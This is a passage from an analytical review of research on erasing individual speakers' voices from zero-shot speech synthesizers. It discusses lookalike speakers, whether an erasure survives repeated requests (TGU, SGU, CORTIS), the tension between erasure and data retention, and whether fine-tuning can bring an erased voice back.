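Erased and retained speakers are different people, but their voices can be similar. Suppose Anna has asked for erasure and Clara, who sounds a lot like her, has not. The model has to treat some range of voices as Anna's. If the range is narrow, recordings of Anna with a cold or on a bad phone line may fall outside it, and the model will copy them. If the range is wide, it will include Clara's voice, and she won't be able to use the model to copy it.

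Kim and colleagues tested for the second mistake on VoiceBox. They selected the retained speakers' prompts that had a similarity above 0.40 to a prompt from any of the ten erased speakers, then measured how well each model copied those voices.

| Model | SIM, lookalikes | Change | SIM, all retained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.637 | – | 0.649 | – |
| TGU | 0.622 | −0.015 | 0.631 | −0.018 |
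| SGU | 0.411 | −0.226 | 0.523 | −0.126 |
| Negative gradient | 0.393 | −0.244 | 0.437 | −0.212 |
| KL divergence | 0.316 | −0.321 | 0.408 | −0.241 |

TGU affected retained speakers who sound like erased ones no more than it affected other retained speakers. Sample-Guided Unlearning (SGU) reduced speaker similarity almost twice as much for these soundalikes as for retained speakers in general, so it seems to have treated some of them as erased speakers.

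An average can mislead here as well. If TGU had answered a few lookalikes in unrelated voices and copied the others as well as before, the drop of 0.015 would correspond to about 3 percent of their prompts:

$$\frac{0.637 - 0.622}{0.637 - 0.09} \approx 0.027$$

Kim and colleagues also checked whether TGU copied retained speakers less well the more they resembled an erased speaker. If TGU confused the two, the correlation between resemblance and copying quality would be strongly negative, but it was weakly positive, at 0.14. This is reassuring, though it would be useful to compare it with the original model's correlation. If that was much higher, erasure may have made the model worse at copying the retained speakers who sound most like erased ones.

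The test is also fairly easy. A similarity of 0.40 is high for two strangers but low for one person, since three quarters of same-speaker pairs scored at least 0.57. An identical twin, a sibling or a skilled impressionist would be harder to tell apart from Anna, because their recordings might score 0.60 against hers. Many pairs of Anna's own recordings would score no higher, so no similarity threshold could block all of her recordings and admit all of Clara's. Ten erased speakers and a few dozen LibriSpeech readers are unlikely to include many pairs this similar.

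A real service would have far more. Suppose that one person in 10,000 sounds enough like Anna to be mistaken for her. A service with a million users would have about 100 of them. If 1,000 people have asked for erasure, and the chances are independent, the probability that a given user sounds like at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.095$$

A model that could not tell similar voices apart would then block almost one user in ten. *Extrapolating False Alarm Rates in Automatic Speaker Verification* (Sholokhov, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2020) presents models that estimate how often a verification system would accept the closest impostor in a large population, without requiring recordings of that population. A similar estimate for a synthesizer with erased speakers would be more informative than a test on a few dozen speakers.

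Researchers could also search a large corpus for the voice most similar to each erased speaker's, then ask listeners which pairs they confuse. Listeners are necessary because they may rank the similarity of voices differently from a verification model. But they also make many mistakes, and Chen and colleagues cite error rates of 16 to 27 percent for people deciding whether two VoxCeleb1 recordings had the same speaker.

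Even if a model never confused Anna, an erased speaker, with Clara, a retained speaker who sounds like her, anyone with a recording of Clara could still use the model to produce speech that passes for Anna. This is correct behavior under the definition Kim and colleagues use, since the model should copy retained speakers. Anna may see it as a failure if she fears a fraudulent call to her family. The developer could prevent it only by refusing to copy Clara too, which would be unfair to Clara because she has an equal claim to her own voice.

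## Whether an erased voice stays erased

Most results so far come from models tested soon after erasure. A company that runs a synthesizer will keep changing it, for example by adding languages, training on new recordings or erasing more voices. Any of these changes could bring an erased voice back.

Durability is therefore a further condition on whichever criterion the developer has chosen. Let $C(\theta)$ mean that model $\theta$ meets the criterion for every erased speaker, and let $U$ be the set of ordinary later changes. The erased model $\theta^-$ is durable if

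$$C\big(u(\theta^-)\big) \text{ holds for every } u \in U$$

"Ordinary" means changes by people who want the erasure to last. Resisting someone who is trying to undo it is harder.

A model trained without a person's recordings will keep meeting the retrain criterion unless somebody adds those recordings to the training data later. The other criteria have no such guarantee, because they require the model not to imitate that person's voice while it still imitates everyone else's.

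### Five erasures in a row

Kim and colleagues' 2026 study tested one kind of later change, another erasure request. They erased five of the ten speakers from the earlier VoiceBox experiments one at a time, starting each time from the model the previous request had produced. After each request, they stopped using that speaker's recordings for training.

The experiments compared Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU) and Sample-Guided Unlearning (SGU) with a new method, CORTIS. They also tested TGU with two additions from research on image generators. Update normalization penalizes large changes to the weights, and selective fine-tuning changes only the 30 percent of weights that matter most for the current erasure. The table gives speaker similarity (SIM) over the first three erasure requests.

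| Method | First speaker, after request 1 | First speaker, after request 2 | First speaker, after request 3 | Second speaker, after request 3 | Retained speakers, after request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.674 | 0.649 |
| SGU | 0.165 | 0.178 | 0.233 | 0.101 | 0.315 |
| TGU | 0.164 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.546 | 0.582 |
| TGU, update normalization | 0.229 | 0.344 | 0.638 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
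| TGU, selective fine-tuning | 0.154 | 0.482 | 0.553 | 0.434 | 0.548 |
| CORTIS | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.148 | 0.557 |

When TGU erased the second speaker, the first speaker's similarity rose to 0.612, 80 percent of the way back to its original value. The paper's abstract describes earlier speakers as "fully" revived, which is slightly too strong, but 0.612 is a typical score for two real recordings of the same person. The second speaker's voice returned in the same way after the third erasure request.

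The two additions delayed the return but did not prevent it. SGU kept the erased voices suppressed, but only by losing much of its ability to copy anyone. Its score for retained speakers fell with every request and ended far below Kim and colleagues' retention threshold of 0.46. Huang and colleagues describe similar conflicts in image generators when developers erase several people in succession.

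### Why the earlier voices return

For the first erasure request, TGU trains the model to answer the first speaker's prompts in random voices. For the second, it trains on the second speaker, whose voice the model must stop copying, and on retained speakers, whose voices it must keep copying. The first speaker is in neither group, so the loss does not penalize the model for copying that person again.

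Training on the retained speakers meanwhile teaches the model to follow whatever voice is in the prompt. A zero-shot synthesizer can do this even for people it has never trained on, so it can now copy the first erased speaker as well. Kim and colleagues call this catastrophic re-learning. They note that in other fields, strongly protecting the retained data is the standard way to keep repeated erasures from ruining a model. In a synthesizer, the same protection brings back the erased voices.

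The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Learning to make an exception for the second speaker might itself overwrite the exception for the first. A useful control would continue ordinary training after one erasure, without a second request. If the voice still returned, routine updates, as well as new requests, could restore an erased voice.

### Protecting earlier erasures

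CORTIS builds on TGU's training targets and limits which weights can change and in which directions. To choose the weights, it uses Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive a loss is to each weight. For request $i$, let $F_{f_i}$ be this sensitivity for the current erasure, $F_R$ the sensitivity for retained speakers, and $F_{f_1}, \dots, F_{f_{i-1}}$ the sensitivities for earlier erasures. Each weight gets the score

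$$\frac{F_{f_i} + \epsilon}{\max\big(F_R, F_{f_1}, \dots, F_{f_{i-1}}\big) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The score is high for weights that matter to the current erasure and little to anything the model has to preserve. CORTIS trains the top 30 percent and freezes the rest.

The second limit uses a record of earlier training. While erasing a speaker, CORTIS periodically saves the gradients, which show how the training was trying to move the weights, and summarizes them as up to 40 main directions. If the columns of $B$ are the combined directions from earlier requests, each new weight change $\delta$ becomes

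$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - B B^{\top}\delta$$

This subtracts any movement along the saved directions, so that a new erasure cannot push the weights back the way they came.

Both parts seem to help. Without the second limit, the first two speakers' similarities rose to 0.334 and 0.397 after the third request, compared with 0.172 and 0.148 for the full method. Kim and colleagues also cite the small overlap between the weights chosen for different speakers as evidence that the first limit works. This overlap, the number of shared weights divided by the number in either set, ranged from 0.049 to 0.197. But two random selections of 30 percent of the weights would have an overlap of about 0.18, so some pairs of speakers overlapped no less than random selections would.

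Differences in training also confound the comparison with TGU. From the second request on, CORTIS trained for 1,000 steps per speaker, according to the paper's description of the method (its cost table lists 3,000). TGU and its variants trained for about 10,000 steps, with a peak learning rate ten times as high. Training for fewer steps at a lower learning rate is less likely to undo an earlier erasure. The study didn't test TGU with the shorter schedule, so it's unclear how much of CORTIS's advantage comes from the difference in training.

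Over all five requests, CORTIS gave these results:

| After request | Highest SIM among erased speakers | SIM, retained speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.602 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.553 |
| 3 | 0.172 | 0.557 |
| 4 | 0.198 | 0.562 |
| 5 | 0.178 | 0.527 |

After the fifth request, every erased speaker scored below 0.18, although two had scored between 0.19 and 0.20 after the fourth. The speech remained intelligible. This is good evidence that a second or third request need not undo the first.

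CORTIS also reduced similarity for retained speakers by 19 percent, from 0.649 to 0.527. When TGU erased ten speakers together in 2025, the score for retained speakers was still 0.631. If similarity under CORTIS kept falling at its average rate, it would drop below 0.46 at about the eighth request. This is a rough estimate because the decline was uneven, but a public service could receive thousands of requests.

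Results may also vary a lot from run to run. When Kim and colleagues saved 20, 30 or 40 directions per speaker, the scores for retained speakers after three requests were 0.568, 0.476 and 0.557. There is no obvious reason for the middle setting to be the worst, so chance may produce differences almost as large as the total loss over five requests.

The main experiment used one order of requests and five speakers with very different voices (the highest similarity between any two was 0.233). Requests from people who sound alike might interfere with each other more, or erasing one voice might partly erase the other. The study's demo page lists it as under submission, so it may not yet have passed peer review.

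### What the provider has to keep

A provider could also prevent re-learning by including every earlier speaker in each new round of TGU training. But this requires keeping recordings that some of these people asked the provider to delete, a conflict that Kim and colleagues call the data retention paradox.

They also object to the training time, which they estimate at 87.5 hours to erase three speakers together and 29 hours to process one new request. These figures assume that three speakers need three times as many steps as one. But in their 2025 paper, Kim and colleagues erased three speakers together in 10,000 steps, the same number they used for one, and reached a similarity of 0.159. Training on everyone's recordings may therefore take much less time than estimated, at least for small groups, though it would still conflict with deletion.

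CORTIS avoids keeping the audio, but not everything derived from it. For each erased speaker, the provider stores the Fisher scores and the saved directions, both of which come from that person's recordings. Kim and colleagues reject a rival method partly for this kind of reason. That method erases each speaker from a separate copy of the original model and merges the weight changes. They argue that the separate copies are products of the speakers' data, and that the provider would also have to keep the original model, which can still copy everyone. (The merged model also worked less well, with a similarity of 0.563 for the third speaker.)

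The files that CORTIS keeps are not recordings, and nobody has shown that they reveal what a person sounds like. But Kim and colleagues did not test whether they do, and a speaker who wants every trace of their data deleted could reasonably object to CORTIS keeping these files.

The paradox is less serious for someone who only wants to prevent imitation, because they can let the provider keep a recording for that purpose. Bogen and colleagues describe a precedent at Facebook, which asked people to upload the intimate images they wanted kept off the platform so it could recognize and remove copies.

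Checking whether an erasure lasts also requires a recording of the speaker, since the only direct test is to prompt the updated model with that voice. A provider that has deleted its copies could let erased speakers run this test themselves after each update, using only a few seconds of their own speech.

### Whether anything leaves the weights

Because erased voices returned, TGU may have only suppressed the model's ability to copy them, leaving it in the weights but keeping it from affecting the output. A developer might hope instead for removal, which would leave nothing to revive.

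This distinction is hard to apply to a zero-shot synthesizer. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) explain a similar problem in language models with a toy example in *UnUnlearning*. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. A developer can delete the concept of a tiger, but must keep "big" and "striped" for zebras and "cat" for other cats. A user can then use those concepts to define a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues argue that even a model that never trained on tigers would have this weakness.

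A voice prompt works like that definition because it specifies one combination of the pitches, timbres and accents that the synthesizer has to keep for other speakers.

Removing the ability to copy one voice is not well defined as long as the model must keep its general ability to copy voices. One could say the ability is gone if the model is no closer to having it than a model that never had it, but this requires a reference model that copies everyone except the erased speaker without having learned to make an exception. A model retrained without the speaker's recordings does not qualify, because it can still copy the speaker. It can only serve as a reference for removing the influence of those recordings, which is therefore well defined.

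TGU and CORTIS are better understood as suppression stored in the weights. The sequential experiment supports this, because the first speaker's voice returned without further training on that person's recordings. Bogen and colleagues likewise class most changes to a trained generative model as output suppression, and say these changes resemble alignment techniques more than unlearning.

Suppression can still be easy or hard to undo, so a practical measure of its durability is how much data and training it takes to bring a voice back.

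### Training a voice back in

In 2025, Kim and colleagues tested whether someone with recordings of the ten erased speakers could restore their voices by training the TGU model further. They tried this with about 15 minutes and with about one minute of audio per speaker.

| Model | SIM, erased speakers | SIM, retained speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| TGU | 0.169 | 0.631 |
| TGU, retrained on 15 minutes per speaker | 0.735 | 0.303 |
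| TGU, retrained on 1 minute per speaker | 0.162 | 0.226 |

With 15 minutes of audio, the voices returned, but the model became much worse at copying anybody else. Kim and colleagues interpret this as new learning rather than recovery of the old ability. In their view, the training had turned a zero-shot synthesizer into an ordinary one for ten speakers. They add that anyone with that much audio could get a similar result from another text-to-speech model.

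Researchers could test this interpretation by giving the original model the same training. It would probably also lose much of its ability to copy other people's voices, because it would be trained on only ten. If its score for retained speakers also fell to about 0.3, the damage would come from the narrow training data and would not show that TGU had removed anything.

The model retrained without the ten speakers would be a second control. It already copies them with a similarity of 0.687, so it would probably end near 0.735 too. If all three models ended with about the same score, we could not use their final scores to tell recovery from new learning. A synthesizer that cannot copy voices from a prompt and has to learn the ten speakers from the same audio would be a more informative comparison. If the TGU model needed much less audio than that synthesizer, some of its old ability probably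 survived.

The low score for the erased speakers in the one-minute result is weak evidence that their erasure was durable, because the model hardly copied anyone. Its similarity to retained speakers was only 0.226. The run with one minute of audio was also shorter than the run with 15 minutes, so the amount of audio may not be the only reason their results differ.

Kim and colleagues concluded that nobody could restore the original zero-shot model in this way, but their 2026 results weaken the broader impression that TGU's erasure is hard to reverse. The first speaker's similarity returned to 0.612 during the provider's own training on other people, while retained speakers still scored 0.563. An attacker could still use another synthesizer, but that affects how much harm a failed erasure adds, not whether the erasure lasts.

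### When anyone can download the weights

If a company runs the synthesizer on its own servers, steering it during generation can erase voices more durably than changing its weights. TruS, which Lee and colleagues developed for F5-TTS, handles each new erasure request by adding the speaker to a list. Because the weights stay the same, a new request cannot bring back a voice erased earlier. After a model update, the company would have to recompute the average activations that TruS uses, which takes only 30 recordings from retained speakers.

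Once the weights are public, users can run the model without TruS. A change to the weights is part of the released model, so it protects the speaker from people who use the model as released, which may include most casual users. But many people download a model to train it further, for example to add an accent or language, and this could unintentionally revive an erased voice. Kim and colleagues did not test this, and they list deliberate attempts to recover a voice as an open problem. CORTIS limits the weight changes only while the person training the model applies its rules. Other developers would need the saved directions to apply them, and publishing those would mean releasing data derived from the recordings of people who had asked for erasure.

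F5-TTS is open source, so a new version with some speakers erased would not change the copies that people have already downloaded. Someone who requests erasure after a release can be protected only in later versions, whichever method the developer uses.
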